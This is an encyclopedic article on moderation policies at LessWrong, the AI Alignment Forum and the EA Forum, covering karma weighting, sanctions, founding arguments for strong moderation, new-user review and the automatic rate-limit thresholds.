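# Moderation policies and discourse norms on AI safety discussion forums

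## The forums, the people who run them and the tools they have

LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) are three connected discussion websites where people argue about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and how to reduce them. Anyone can read them, but a few small teams decide who may write there, which posts most visitors see and who has to leave. Moderation on these sites means those decisions and the rules and habits behind them.

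### Three sites, two organizations

LessWrong is the oldest of the three. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started blogging in 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of human judgment. In 2009 he moved to LessWrong, a new community site, according to Ruby's *LessWrong FAQ*. Its official subject was and still is rationality, or how to reach true beliefs and good decisions. Yudkowsky and the readers he attracted brought AI to the site as a topic.

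By 2015, activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak, according to the site's history on the EA Forum's wiki. Oliver Habryka founded a team in 2017 to revive it, as he recalled when that team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. The relaunched site opened late in 2017. Users voted on whether to continue under Habryka or make the site a read-only archive. Lightcone, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, still runs LessWrong, though the domain name appears to belong to MIRI.

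Donors fund LessWrong. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that LessWrong and its other projects, excluding its conference venue, had used about $1.7 million in donations that year. Lightcone asked for about $2 million to get through 2026 and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. In June 2026, Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page on the donation site Every.org showed $1,457,155.

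Lightcone also runs the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 for researchers who work on making AI systems do what people intend. The forum shares user accounts with LessWrong, and every Alignment Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong with an omega sign beside its title. These posts have two scores, one from each site.

The EA Forum belongs to a different organization, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. People in the movement try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and AI risk is one of its main causes. According to the forum's wiki page about itself, *Effective Altruism Forum*, the site began in 2014 with material from an earlier group blog, and a new version with a dedicated team followed in 2018. CEA took the forum over from its early managers. One of them, signing as Ryan, welcomed the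 handover in the comments on *Changes to the EA Forum*, writing that he had moved into research, CEA had grown, and it no longer made sense for him to run the site.

For years all three sites ran on the same open-source software, which is why their buttons, votes and categories look alike, but that is ending. LessWrong rebuilt its copy of the code in 2025, and Ollie Etherington announced in *EA Forum Update* (2026) that CEA had begun writing a new codebase. The first pages to move account for a little over 80% of the EA Forum's traffic, and he expected the rest to take 12 to 18 months. The two sites' tools are still similar, but each team can now change its own independently.

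An author can publish the same essay on LessWrong and the EA Forum, but each site has its own comments, so the same argument can be discussed under two sets of rules. From the start, CEA's staff intended to keep the comments separate. In the discussion under *What's changing with the new Forum*, one of them expected the two sites to differ somewhat in moderation guidelines, standards and topics.

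### Who moderates

In 2023 the core LessWrong team had three members. Ruby, then its leader, explained that each decision was one person's responsibility. Ruby decided site policy, Raemon decided which new users were welcome and what to do about troublesome ones, and RobertM was in charge of the code. Habryka had long been chief moderator but no longer did the daily work.

He has since become much more visible. He announced the best-known ban of 2025 in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, where he described himself as head admin since the relaunch. Lightcone called moderation the central theme of its non-programming work on LessWrong that year. The moderators sometimes disagree publicly. In a comment on *New LessWrong editor, also an update to our LLM policy*, one of them posted a "somewhat-dissenting-mod-opinion" and worried more than Habryka and Robert about how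 machine-written text would affect the site's culture.

The EA Forum had five moderators and six active advisors in August 2025, according to Lizka Vaintrob's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, which CEA's staff have maintained since she left. CEA's *EA Forum update (June 2025)* advertised for volunteer "facilitators" to approve accounts that are not spam, put new posts in the right category and pass problems to the moderators.

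Sarah Cheng, the EA Forum's head moderator, left in 2026. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (Cheng, 2026), she wrote that she had handed the forum and its moderation team to Toby Tremlett. CEA had cut the forum's staff from about five full-time positions to about two during 2025, and she estimated the number at a little over 1.5 in 2026. She no longer thought the hands-off moderation of 2021 suited the forum, because she had stopped trusting the community to correct itself. She also regretted that drama brought the most engagement and the worst comment sections.

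### One post, from submission to reader

LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first post and first comment before anyone else can read them, according to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*. If they reject a post, it goes onto a public page of rejected content without the author's name. If they accept it, they also check the user's next few submissions before making them an approved user, whose writing goes live without prior review. The EA Forum is looser, and generally keeps a first post off the front page only until an administrator has checked it for spam and breaches of the norms.

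A moderator next classifies the essay as either a frontpage post or a personal blog post. Most visitors see frontpage posts by default. On LessWrong, these should be broadly relevant to the site's main interests, unlikely to become dated, and written to explain more than to persuade. Everything else goes to the author's personal blog, which can cover almost any subject. Readers can still find personal blog posts on the author's profile, in the list of all posts, or by changing a setting, but a casual visitor will probably never come across them. The EA Forum uses the same two categories and files posts for or against a political candidate, for example, under personal blog.

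Readers' votes help decide how long a post stays in view. LessWrong ranks its latest posts by score and age, using a formula borrowed from the technology news site Hacker News, so posts with many upvotes sink more slowly. Since 2025 the front page has also had a feed based on predictions of what each reader wants. LessWrong's moderators also pick about three frontpage posts a week as "curated" and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

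Readers can comment below an essay and report comments they think break a rule. A moderator may step in at any point, even long after the essay has left the front page.

### Karma

The score on a post or comment is its karma, and a user's own karma is the sum over everything that user has written. Votes do not all count the same. Each user can cast a normal vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down, and the weight of both grows with the voter's karma. On LessWrong, as jimrandomh and others set out in the site's documentation, a normal vote is worth 1 point from a newcomer and 2 from anyone with at least 1,000 karma. The spread in strong votes is far wider:

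| Voter's karma | Points per strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 (the maximum) |

One strong downvote from a user with 10,000 karma cancels the normal upvotes of nine newcomers. Comments also have a second vote for agreement or disagreement, so readers can upvote a good argument even if they reject its conclusion.

Users have argued about the weighting. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one user thought the scale too steep, with a new user's strong upvote counting for 2 and a high-karma user's for 8. This user said a couple of heavy downvotes could bury a reasonable comment in threads on animal welfare. Another replied that weighted votes helped make moderation sustainable, and that most posts below zero deserved to be there. That reply is hard to dismiss because the EA Forum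 has fewer than two full-time staff. Voters do most of the daily sorting, and votes count for more when they come from users whose earlier writing the community liked.

Because the forums rely so heavily on votes, they have rules against manipulating them. The EA Forum's moderators "will almost certainly ban" anyone who votes on many of a user's contributions simply because of who wrote them, or who votes on the same post from several accounts. Votes are normally private, even from administrators, but administrators reserve the right to look at them when they suspect abuse. LessWrong also forbids users from upvoting themselves with second accounts or campaigning for votes.

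### The moderators' tools

LessWrong's list of sanctions has four steps: warnings, rate limits, temporary bans and full bans. In practice, moderators on both sites also have some gentler tools, and two that apply to a piece of writing but leave its author free to keep posting. The tools are listed below, roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Tool | Effect | Who or what can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
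| Public reminder | A moderator restates a norm in the thread | Staff |
| Warning | A moderator tells a user, publicly or in private, to stop | Staff, sometimes after a software alert |
| Moving a post | The post leaves the default front page for the personal blog category | Staff, with help from volunteers on the EA Forum |
| Deletion | The post or comment disappears from view | Staff; some authors, for comments on their own posts |
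| Rate limit | The user can post or comment only so often | Software, from votes; staff, at their discretion |
| Temporary ban | The user cannot take part for a set time | Staff |
| Permanent ban | The user cannot come back | Staff |

The order is approximate. A writer may well mind a deleted essay more than a week-long rate limit, and a moderator can skip steps.

LessWrong's software automatically flags users for a new moderator review if their karma is negative or several of their submissions in a row have been voted down. It also automatically imposes rate limits based on votes. Cheng announced that the EA Forum's moderators had adopted the same limits, and the section after next gives the thresholds. In a comment on the guide to norms, a user reported receiving a warning after the system notified staff that he voted unusually often on another user's comments. He suspected a false positive.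 He also regretted that such warnings now seemed to be private, since a public one would have let others discuss whether it was fair.

Users with high karma can moderate the comments under their own posts, as a member of the forum's staff confirmed, a little tentatively, in the discussion of *How to use the Forum*. On LessWrong, this power includes the author ban, which stops a user from commenting on that author's posts but not on anyone else's. Only staff can impose a site ban, which stops a user from posting, commenting or voting anywhere on the forum.

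The EA Forum's public list of *Moderator Comments* has examples from both ends of this range. JP Addison warned a user for incivility and bad faith. He added that he would not have recommended a public warning for that comment alone, but that the team had less patience with people who had not yet shown that they could take part productively. Will Aldred announced a six-month ban for "flamebait and trolling". When another banned user came back under a new name, Francis Burke banned the new account too, explaining that a ban applies to the person, not the account.

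### Why the rules of a private forum matter

Nobody has a right to post on LessWrong, and its staff have never claimed otherwise. Ruby wrote in 2023 that the site was not a democracy and that people who disliked its decisions could leave. This doesn't fully settle who should be allowed to post, as it would on most hobby forums, because much of the AI safety field's discussion happens on these sites.

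Lightcone, in its account of the Alignment Forum's purpose, says a newcomer in 2017 could hardly learn AI safety from public material and needed to talk directly with a few core researchers. By 2020, it says, someone could get a fair grounding from 20 to 30 hours of reading on LessWrong. Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind gave a less favorable assessment that year, saying he thought the Alignment Forum had raised the quality of the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

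Funders also read the forums. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large foundation that used to support Lightcone, called LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of AI safety research agendas. He relied partly on two surveys of people the foundation thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks, including AI. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. In the second survey, about 40 respondents put LessWrong, not counting Yudkowsky's writing, among their top four influences, compared with about 125 for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. Rose doubted that this method would pick up harm, because the foundation had invited people who had ended up in the field. The surveys would have missed someone who gave up on AI safety after a bad reception on LessWrong.

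Lightcone goes further, claiming in a fundraising appeal that ideas from LessWrong have "clearly" and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Those leaders could have been influenced by the site's ideas without reading it today. Matt Clifford, chair of a British government research agency, is a more independent source. He visited China before an international AI summit and said the list of risks people there wanted to discuss was extremely similar to one in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. He did not know how much the forums had caused this similarity.

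Lightcone reported that almost twice as many people visited LessWrong in 2025 as in previous years, and that page views rose by about 65%. The site had about 4.2 million users and 22 million views in total. Hundreds to thousands of people a day arrived through language models. The amount of new writing more than tripled, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. Staff had far more enforcement work than before, even though a redesigned moderation screen cut processing time by around 40%.

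## The founding arguments for strong moderation

LessWrong's moderators still rely on an argument that Yudkowsky made in April 2009, the year the site opened. He claimed in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. The team's 2023 announcement of a change in moderation policy, its guide for new users and its announcement of automatic rate limits all link to the essay.

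### How a forum declines

Yudkowsky compares a forum to a well-kept garden. When a poor contributor, whom he calls a fool, joins, the level of discussion drops a little, or a lot if the fool writes a great deal. The damage is worst when the fool is just articulate enough that the regulars feel they have to reply, because the fool then dominates the conversation. The forum becomes less fun. Its old members stay for the moment because they have put years into it, but it attracts fewer good new ones. Then a second fool arrives, the two start talking to each other, and some old members leave. Those with the highest standards and the best opportunities elsewhere leave first, which lowers the level of discussion again and gives the next-best members a reason to follow.

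Yudkowsky thinks communities act too late because they can decline without anyone doing anything outrageous. While things are going well, members tell themselves that a tolerant group can put up with one fool, and "less fun" seems like a feeble excuse for censorship. He believes many of them learned their horror of censorship at universities, where high fees and the fear of bad grades keep disruptive people out or quiet before any debate begins. A public forum doesn't have those barriers, so members who refuse to exclude anyone have to put up with the disruption themselves.

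Yudkowsky also gives a political reason. People distrust whoever holds the power to ban, so in a divided community any attempt to use that power looks like a coup. He attributes this to an egalitarian instinct against chieftains. He says he often urged moderators to act, including some who opposed him in a group's internal politics, but they did too little because they doubted themselves. He thinks a moderator who waits to be certain of being right will act far too late.

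LessWrong had a karma system, unlike the earlier communities he had watched die, so he ended the essay by telling ordinary readers to downvote. He bet that when someone wanted to downvote a comment for low quality but hesitated for fear of groupthink, the comment really was bad at least nine times out of ten.

### Can readers be trusted to downvote?

Yudkowsky offered no evidence for the nine in ten figure, and the first replies to his essay gave some reasons to doubt it. One new user, a self-described "complete poser" who barely knew the site's vocabulary, had mostly pointed out flaws in other people's comments and had quickly earned over 50 karma. Another promised to start downvoting despite feeling "very uncertain" about judging quality. Someone replied that people who downvote what they don't understand will drag the discussion down to the level of the least competent.

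Votes also miss comments that are accurate but unpleasant. In *Models of moderation*, which he wrote before LessWrong introduced new moderation tools in February 2018, Habryka admitted that he felt uncomfortable downvoting a comment he thought correct, even when its subtext seemed to be damaging the conversation. A commenter on his post also said that the worst offenders on the old site had not cared about their reputations. They had created large numbers of fake accounts or posted a hundred comments a day on a pet subject. In the commenter's experience, only a small registration fee and a ban after two or three strikes had worked against such people.

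LessWrong had both a voting system and Yudkowsky's advice to use it, but its activity still collapsed in the following years. This suggests that downvoting was not enough, though it doesn't prove that firmer moderators would have saved the site, since its writers had many reasons to leave.

### Can anyone leave?

Yudkowsky's other premise is that "anyone can walk out" of an online community. He argues that a forum therefore has to stay enjoyable, or its best members will leave. He also thinks this freedom makes strong moderators tolerable, since a user who dislikes the person in charge can leave, as he says he once did himself. He writes that a community with truly abusive moderators is probably not worth saving, and that people allege such abuse more often than it happens.

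In August 2025, Habryka relied on the same freedom to leave when he banned Said Achmiz, a prolific critic, for three years. He felt comfortable governing LessWrong with few checks and balances because people had many other places online to read and discuss ideas.

The sharpest objection to this came in May 2026 in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, by a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 LessWrong posts. The author went back to Habryka's 2017 strategy for reviving the site, in which Habryka cited an essay by Anna Salamon, a prominent member of the rationalist community around LessWrong, as very important to him. Salamon wanted a single place for the community's conversation, where everyone could be assumed to have read the same posts and where other people would call out a writer who ignored evidence. If LessWrong has become that place, a user who leaves it also loses the community's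 conversation. The author accepts that "our website, our rules" may be a fair position, but argues that LessWrong's leaders can't present the site as the community's common home when they want support and as one private forum among many when someone challenges them.

This seems logically right to me, but it matters who is leaving. A well-known writer can start a blog and take readers along, but if a little-known critic starts one, the people who most need to see the criticism will keep reading LessWrong. The threat of exit therefore puts much more pressure on moderators to please popular authors than to be fair to obscure commenters.

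### Habryka's five frames

Yudkowsky had wanted to protect good members from fools, but by 2018 the worry had changed. Several top authors were telling Habryka that they preferred not to publish on LessWrong because they expected aggressive and needlessly critical comments. His *Models of moderation* describes five ways of looking at moderation, which he called frames, rather than a single theory of what to do.

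| Frame | The problem | Some of the remedies it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Microeconomic | People compete for limited resources, and bad behavior can pay | Charge karma for harmful habits, such as steering a thread into talk about the thread itself |
| Safety | People who feel attacked stop thinking openly | Make moderation predictable; let trusted users moderate their own posts |
| Bandwidth | A conversation has room for only so many voices | Give more room to people with expertise or a good record |
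| Methodology | Some ways of reasoning work better than others | Write guidelines based on scientific method; sort comments by purpose |
| Libertarian | Nobody knows in advance which policies will work | Let users run their own spaces, then copy what succeeds |

Habryka thought most of these recommendations were compatible, but some conflict. Under the libertarian frame, users would get complete power over the comments on their own blogs. Under the safety frame, only some users should have that power, because commenters become afraid if anyone can delete their work. The safety frame also accounts for a danger that Yudkowsky had brushed aside. Users fear each other when there is too little moderation, but they fear the moderators and hesitate to post when there is too much or they can't predict it. Habryka was most worried about safety at the time, yet he thought it dangerous for moderators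 to police people's tone, and he did not reach a synthesis.

In the comments, one user first proposed a short list of rules like those of a Reddit forum, then decided that moderators should act "by whim" and let the rules be a summary of what they did. A moderator agreed in principle but said the work was emotionally draining, because every decision seemed likely to bring demands for a detailed explanation. Another participant didn't mind that strain, since it discouraged micromanagement.

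The reply to this participant was that a moderator can easily explain a decision to one rude person a week, but has seventy times as many explanations to write if ten people each post a bad comment every day. Meanwhile, visitors would see the bad comments unanswered and conclude that the good discussion was happening somewhere else.

### The Public Archipelago

Raymond Arnold, the moderator who posts as Raemon, developed the libertarian frame into a plan. In *Meta-tations on Moderation* (February 2018), he observed that much of the community's progress over the previous five years had taken place on scattered blogs and in Facebook threads, private documents and unrecorded conversations. He admitted that he would have preferred a Facebook thread to a LessWrong discussion if he hadn't been working on the site. He said that people he respected helped him improve an idea on Facebook, but on LessWrong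 they tended to attack parts of it that didn't matter or make him explain the basics again.

Arnold's fix came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger. In Alexander's thought experiment, factions in one country agree that nobody may harm anyone else but keep fighting over what counts as harm. Then someone discovers an archipelago of empty islands. Each faction can move to an island and live by its own rules, so a bold experiment needs only a handful of willing people instead of a majority.

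Each author's posts on LessWrong would be an island. One author might ask commenters to accept certain assumptions and explore what follows from them. Another might demand a full justification for every claim, or admit only people who know graduate-level mathematics. Arnold also suggested personal blog posts where people could comment only in poetry. Unlike private Facebook threads, these discussions would stay public, so anyone could read them, learn from them and criticize them elsewhere. The team gave authors tools to enforce their rules, including the author ban.

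He knew that authors might use these powers to silence opponents. He answered that moderators would intervene if an author deleted comments from everyone who disagreed even slightly, and that a critic who lost access to one comment section could still write a separate post. He conceded that some readers of the original post would then overestimate how widely a controversial idea was accepted. He also said that critics would not automatically reach the author's audience, which he thought was good because it would push them to write better critiques.

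Arnold sided with authors for two reasons. He argued that criticism is easier to produce than new ideas and that LessWrong had plenty of it. He also quoted Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who could hardly think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had changed his organization's views. Karnofsky said its useful criticism came from a small group of well-informed people who followed the work closely. Arnold cited Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), which was among the site's most upvoted posts, as evidence that LessWrong rewards serious dissent. But Karnofsky was already well known when he wrote it, so its reception is weak evidence of how an unknown critic would be received.

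### Who benefits from a comment?

A correction under a popular post is what economists call a public good, something that benefits many people whether or not they paid for it. Everyone who reads the post later can use the correction, while the author bears most of the embarrassment. If the author alone decides whether it stays up, they are likely to give too little weight to those readers.

The 2026 critic of the Achmiz ban makes this case without the economic vocabulary. The critic says an error deserves a comment even if the argument doesn't depend on it and the author doesn't care about it, because it might mislead a reader. On this view, Arnold's separate post is a poor substitute because the people who saw the mistake may never see the reply.

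Arnold could answer that the post is a public good too. If hostile comments persuade a good writer to stay on Facebook, LessWrong's readers lose the essay as well as the corrections. He wrote that a forum suffers a chilling effect whether authors can delete comments that annoy them or cannot have the discussion they want. Neither side measured which loss was larger, so the argument came down to which one people found more worrying.

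A commenter on *Models of moderation* had suggested a compromise. The commenter preferred needlessly critical comments to no comments, but thought authors should be able to end a post with "please be gentle" or "fight me". Other users or moderators would then downvote or delete comments that ignored the request. This would have given authors some choice of norms without making them enforce those norms.

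### A plan that hardly started

Fourteen months later, Arnold reported in *Open Problems in Archipelago* that not much had come of his plan. Authors with 2,000 karma could delete comments and ban users from their posts, but they rarely did. An island's owner needed interesting ideas, the energy to look after the discussion and the nerve to tell people to go away, and few users had all three. One user said he had looked for the delete function and could not find it. Another, inspired by the original post, had written little because too few people on LessWrong cared about his subjects, a problem that better moderation tools would not have solved.

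In a reply, Habryka said they had never given the archipelago "a real shot" in the site's design or culture. Arnold agreed that they had not tried it fairly online, though he also wondered whether the problem was intractable or his approach wrong. Habryka was happier with the larger communities. He thought the Alignment Forum was working well, and he counted the coexistence of LessWrong and the EA Forum as a kind of archipelago. Discussion of AI alignment was also the closest thing to a success on Arnold's list, since it was technical enough to keep most people out without bans.

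### The EA Forum's starting point

The EA Forum started with a friendlier view of its users. Its guide to norms presents the forum as a joint project, and its rules begin with kindness, relevance and honesty. The forum treats someone who writes a poor comment, at least at first, as a colleague who could do better. Arnold wanted to let authors choose gentler discussions for themselves, whereas the EA Forum asks everyone to be kind. This protects writers who would never dare to ban anyone, but it leaves less room for people who would enjoy a rougher argument.

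The two traditions are connected. For example, when Sarah Cheng explained in July 2026 why she had lost faith in hands-off moderation of the EA Forum, she linked to *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*.

### One person's taste or many cultures

Shortly before he banned Achmiz, Habryka wrote in a long argument about moderation that he cared about archipelagos and thought central control of culture was difficult and bad. Four days later, in the same thread, he wrote that LessWrong needed a culture "driven by someone with taste" who trusted their own judgment. The 2026 critic quotes both statements and finds the first hard to believe. Authors who disliked Achmiz could already ban him from their own posts, so the critic argues that Habryka had no need, under the archipelago model, to remove him from everyone else's.

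The two statements are less contradictory if an archipelago needs a central authority, which Arnold's plan always had. He expected frontpage posts to meet a common standard, though he wasn't sure anyone could formally specify it, and he kept the team's right to take moderation powers away from authors who misused them. Someone therefore had to decide which local cultures were acceptable, and that person's taste would matter a great deal. The texts leave open how far this authority should reach, including whether it should extend to a commenter whom some authors want gone and others want to keep.

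## Review of new users and automatic rate limits

Arnold's archipelago relied on authors to moderate their own discussions, but in the spring of 2023 LessWrong's moderators faced an influx of people that no single author could handle. AI was in the news, *Time* had published an article in which Yudkowsky called for a halt to the development of advanced systems, and many people came to the site to argue about it. By the team's figures, traffic had doubled in a year.

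On April 4, Arnold announced stricter moderation in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. He wrote that the newcomers seemed to have come for the subject of AI rather than any particular standards of argument. He expected that, within about a day, users would need some karma, probably between 1 and 10 points, to vote, and a moderator would have to approve a new user's comments before they appeared. Arnold compared the site to a university, which has room for undergraduates as well as professors but doesn't admit everyone who applies. He was less sure what to do about low-quality criticism. He found "something sketchy about rejecting criticism", but he thought a lot of it was poorly thought out or repeated old discussions.

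### Where to set the bar

Later that month, Ruby sketched a quality scale from 0, for spam, to 7, for the work of the very top researchers. Until then, moderators had let in anything at level 2 or above, meaning writing that was mostly readable or at least earnest. They often approved a post and then downvoted it. Ruby now expected to draw the line somewhere between 2.5 and 4. A level 3 contribution doesn't seem very wrong or confused, and a level 4 contribution doesn't ask beginners' questions.

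Ruby treated the decision as a classification problem. Moderators with a given level of judgment can reject fewer good posts only by accepting more bad ones. When few people are joining, a bad post does little harm, so it makes sense to be generous. If ten times as many people arrive, the site can't absorb the bad posts, and moderators have to turn away some good writers to keep them out. The standard for a first post therefore depends on how many people are joining as well as on the post's merit.

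### What happens to a first post

In a comment under the announcement, a moderator described a first post as "something like an admissions-essay". Moderators had many submissions to read each day and little time for each, so the moderator advised newcomers to explain who the post was for and what its main point was in about three sentences near the top. Fiction and long manifestos were more likely to fail, though the moderator thought both could be valuable on LessWrong. The moderator also advised newcomers to build some credibility with shorter posts before publishing a manifesto.

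Ruby drafted an explanation for people whose submissions the moderators had rejected. The reasons for rejection included ignoring well-known replies to an argument, poor reasoning, unclear writing, too little content for a whole post, and rudeness. Rejected users could message the team or submit again, but the moderators didn't promise to reply and would not get into a long exchange. Ruby also wrote that the moderators tried hard not to reject anything merely because they disagreed with it.

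The public page of rejected content was supposed to let people check that claim. Ruby hoped that some users would read through it and point out mistakes. Readers can see from the page whether moderators rejected a good argument, but not who decided against submitting one. Review can also delay an accepted newcomer's comment until after the conversation has ended.

Some newcomers preferred this system to the old one. One, whose first posts had drawn downvotes and harsh comments, told Ruby that a clear rejection would have been kinder than "death by a thousand cuts". This user wanted moderators to mark rejected posts that could improve with advice, so that volunteers could help their writers and the posts might reach the front page a few weeks later.

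### The higher bar for AI

The moderators held newcomers to a higher standard on AI than on most other subjects because so many of them wrote about it. They recommended an introductory FAQ by Scott Alexander and two opposing essays, by Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano, on how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. They also expected newcomers to know two standard ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would still tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources.

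One moderator suggested that people whose first attempt had fallen short read for about 16 hours, spend about four hours trying to make progress on one question they couldn't already answer, and then write up the result. The moderator was "basically happy" to filter out people who seemed confused and would not put in 20 hours of work.

A draft list of common failures shows what the moderators were trying to keep out. Some newcomers proposed an AI that would do nothing, which doesn't help if other people are building AIs that act. Others proposed giving an AI an instruction that sounded good in English, without explaining how to make the AI do what the instruction meant. A third group argued that the problem was hopeless. The moderator who wrote the list didn't strongly disagree with this group but thought they argued poorly.

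The list also covered people who thought AI risk was a silly worry. The moderator conceded that this was a fairly reasonable first reaction to an extreme-sounding claim, and would have been interested in the first person to raise it. But so many people had already done so that another dismissal added nothing. Skeptics who wanted to take part had to address the arguments, and the moderator said it would be exciting if someone refuted specific claims in Yudkowsky's essay.

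Another participant worried that newcomers would take this to mean they couldn't challenge the community's basic assumptions. This person wanted moderators to reject only arguments that LessWrong had already answered at length, such as the suggestion that people could just unplug a dangerous computer, and thought a newcomer with a good new argument shouldn't have to acknowledge all the earlier discussion. Someone replied that people can hardly know an argument is new if they don't know the standard ones.

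Portia, a user who worked in academia, found the policy hypocritical. She said that LessWrong's members resented being ignored by academics for lacking degrees and peer-reviewed papers, yet now demanded that newcomers master the site's own scattered and very long canon. She argued that outsiders might know relevant things that the regulars didn't, and that explaining an idea to them could expose its weaknesses. She was told that regulars could explain the basics to a few people, but not to a crowd that threatened to outnumber them.

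The moderators' test of familiarity with LessWrong's core readings will probably let in more supporters than skeptics, even if moderators never ask what anyone believes. The readings run to over half a million words, and people who finish them are likely to be people who found them convincing. The moderators did not require newcomers to read all of them, although a mistake that the readings would have corrected could be grounds for rejection. Ruby also came to dislike the idea of turning beginners away completely, and preferred to send them to open threads for introductory questions about AI.

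### Rate limits set by hand

The team reviewed new users and started using rate limits for existing ones. Ruby explained that even a short ban had always felt so serious that moderators had done too little. A rate limit would slow people down while leaving them a chance to improve. In an informal poll, many users preferred rate limits to having the site make their writing less visible. Ruby still feared that some limits were "80% of a ban" but didn't feel that way to the moderators who imposed them.

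At first, moderators set these limits by hand. If a fairly new user averaged less than 1.5 karma per comment over the last 20 comments, a moderator would read the comments and, if they seemed poor, limit the user to one comment a day. The standard was higher for comments about AI. Moderators can still set limits on individual users, and that spring they set one on Said Achmiz, a longtime user.

The early limits went wrong in some obvious ways. One user pointed out that he would have more freedom if he opened a new account, and Habryka warned him that doing so to escape a limit was grounds for a permanent ban. A moderator apologized to him for not explaining when the limit might end. Another user received a limit with a mostly templated message. After she wrote a post about it, a moderator reviewed her comments again, found them mostly fine and lifted the limit.

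Arnold wanted software to do more of this work. In April he suggested limiting every new user to one comment a day and one post a week at first, then loosening the limits as the user earned upvotes. Vladimir Nesov, a longtime user, proposed testing any such system on the early comments of people who had joined in the previous three or four years and become good contributors. If the system would have stopped more than a very few of those comments, he said, LessWrong should not adopt it.

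Arnold later reported that the team had done some testing of this kind and found that a few good users had received downvotes on their first comments. He wasn't very worried, because he thought such people would see that the site had standards and try to meet them, perhaps losing a day. This may be true of the people in the test, but they had all stayed on LessWrong after their bad start, so the test gives little evidence about people who would have given up.

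### How the automatic limits work

Arnold announced the automatic system in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* in June 2023. Moderators were then looking at about 20 posts and comments a day from newer users. The work took about 20 minutes, and he found it emotionally exhausting to keep deciding exactly when to act. The software uses four numbers:

- **Total karma** is the user's overall score.
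- **Recent karma** is the net result of other people's votes on the user's last 20 posts and comments, however old they are.
- **Last month's karma** counts only those of the 20 that the user published in the past 30 days.
- **The number of distinct downvoters** is how many different people have downvoted the user's recent writing. Arnold added it so that one angry person or a small clique could not trigger the stronger limits.

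The thresholds below are the ones he gave as current on January 25, 2025.

| Karma that triggers the limit | Distinct downvoters | Other condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total below 5 | No minimum | None | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total of −1 or less | No minimum | None | 1 comment a day, 1 post every 2 weeks |
| Recent of 1 or less | No minimum | Total below 2,000 | 3 comments a day |
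| Recent of −1 or less | 3 | None listed | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent of −5 or less | 4 | None listed | 1 comment a day |
| Recent of −15 or less | 4 | Total of 500 or less | 1 comment every 3 days |
| Last month's of −30 or less | 5 | Total of −1 or less | 1 comment a week |
| Recent of −15 or less | 4 | None listed | 1 post a week |
| Recent of −30 or less | 5 | Total of −1 or less | 1 post every 2 weeks |
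| Recent of −45 or less | 5 | Total of −1 or less | 1 post every 3 weeks |
| Recent of −60 or less | 5 | Total of −1 or less | 1 post every 4 weeks |
| Last post at −15 or less | 4 | None listed | 1 post a week |
| Last post at −45 or less | 5 | None listed | 1 post every 3 weeks |

More than one limit can apply at once. Most limits based on recent karma don't apply to comments on a user's own posts, but the limits for newcomers and for users with negative total karma do. A newcomer whose first post attracts ten questions can answer only three a day until upvotes raise their total karma to 5. The hourly limit also covers a user's own posts, because Arnold wanted people in a heated argument to take a break wherever it was happening.

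He compared the limit for negative total karma to a spam filter. It would sometimes catch people writing in good faith, and he apologized to them in advance, but they could try again the next day. The harshest comment limit is based only on the past month because someone restricted to one comment a week would need far too long to replace 20 old comments with better ones.

It isn't clear whether established users face all the limits in the table. In a note added to the post, Arnold wrote that the escalating limits now applied only to users with negative karma, because the team lacked a good enough way to avoid limiting the wrong people. He wanted them to take effect only when a moderator would ordinarily have considered a temporary ban. But several limits listed below that note don't require negative karma, and one covers users with more than 2,000 karma. Arnold called his explanation poor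 and hoped to write a clearer one.

A user's report from about a year after the 2025 revision supports the table as written, at least for the mildest of these limits. The user couldn't find a rule in the post that explained a limit on their comments, then found one on LessWrong's moderation page that restricted people to three comments a day unless their last 20 contributions had a net karma of at least 2. The rule as the user quoted it did not mention negative total karma. A moderator replied that the user wasn't showing up as limited.

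### How one opponent can trigger a limit

The difference matters a lot to someone with a good record and one determined opponent. Suppose a user has 3,000 total karma and a recent karma of 6. Four people have each downvoted at least one of the user's last 20 contributions, but other readers' upvotes have outweighed those downvotes. The user then argues with someone whose strong vote is worth 6 points, a weight that requires 1,000 karma. The opponent strongly downvotes two of the user's comments.

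The user's recent karma falls by 12, from 6 to −6. This is below the threshold of −5, and the four earlier downvoters already meet the required minimum. If the table applies as written, the user can now write only one comment a day on other people's posts. The minimum number of downvoters was supposed to prevent this, but the four earlier ones may not have objected to the user's comments in general. If Arnold's note applies to every escalating limit, the user is not limited, because their total karma of 2,988 is not negative.

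A user called bhauth reported this kind of problem in the comments on Arnold's post, saying that one person's strong downvotes on a few replies could be enough to trigger a limit. The comment sarcastically advised users not to reply to foolish comments on their posts, because the other person may strongly downvote the reply. It also advised them not to post correct but unfamiliar facts, because readers who don't know them will mark their disagreement, and karma downvotes will follow.

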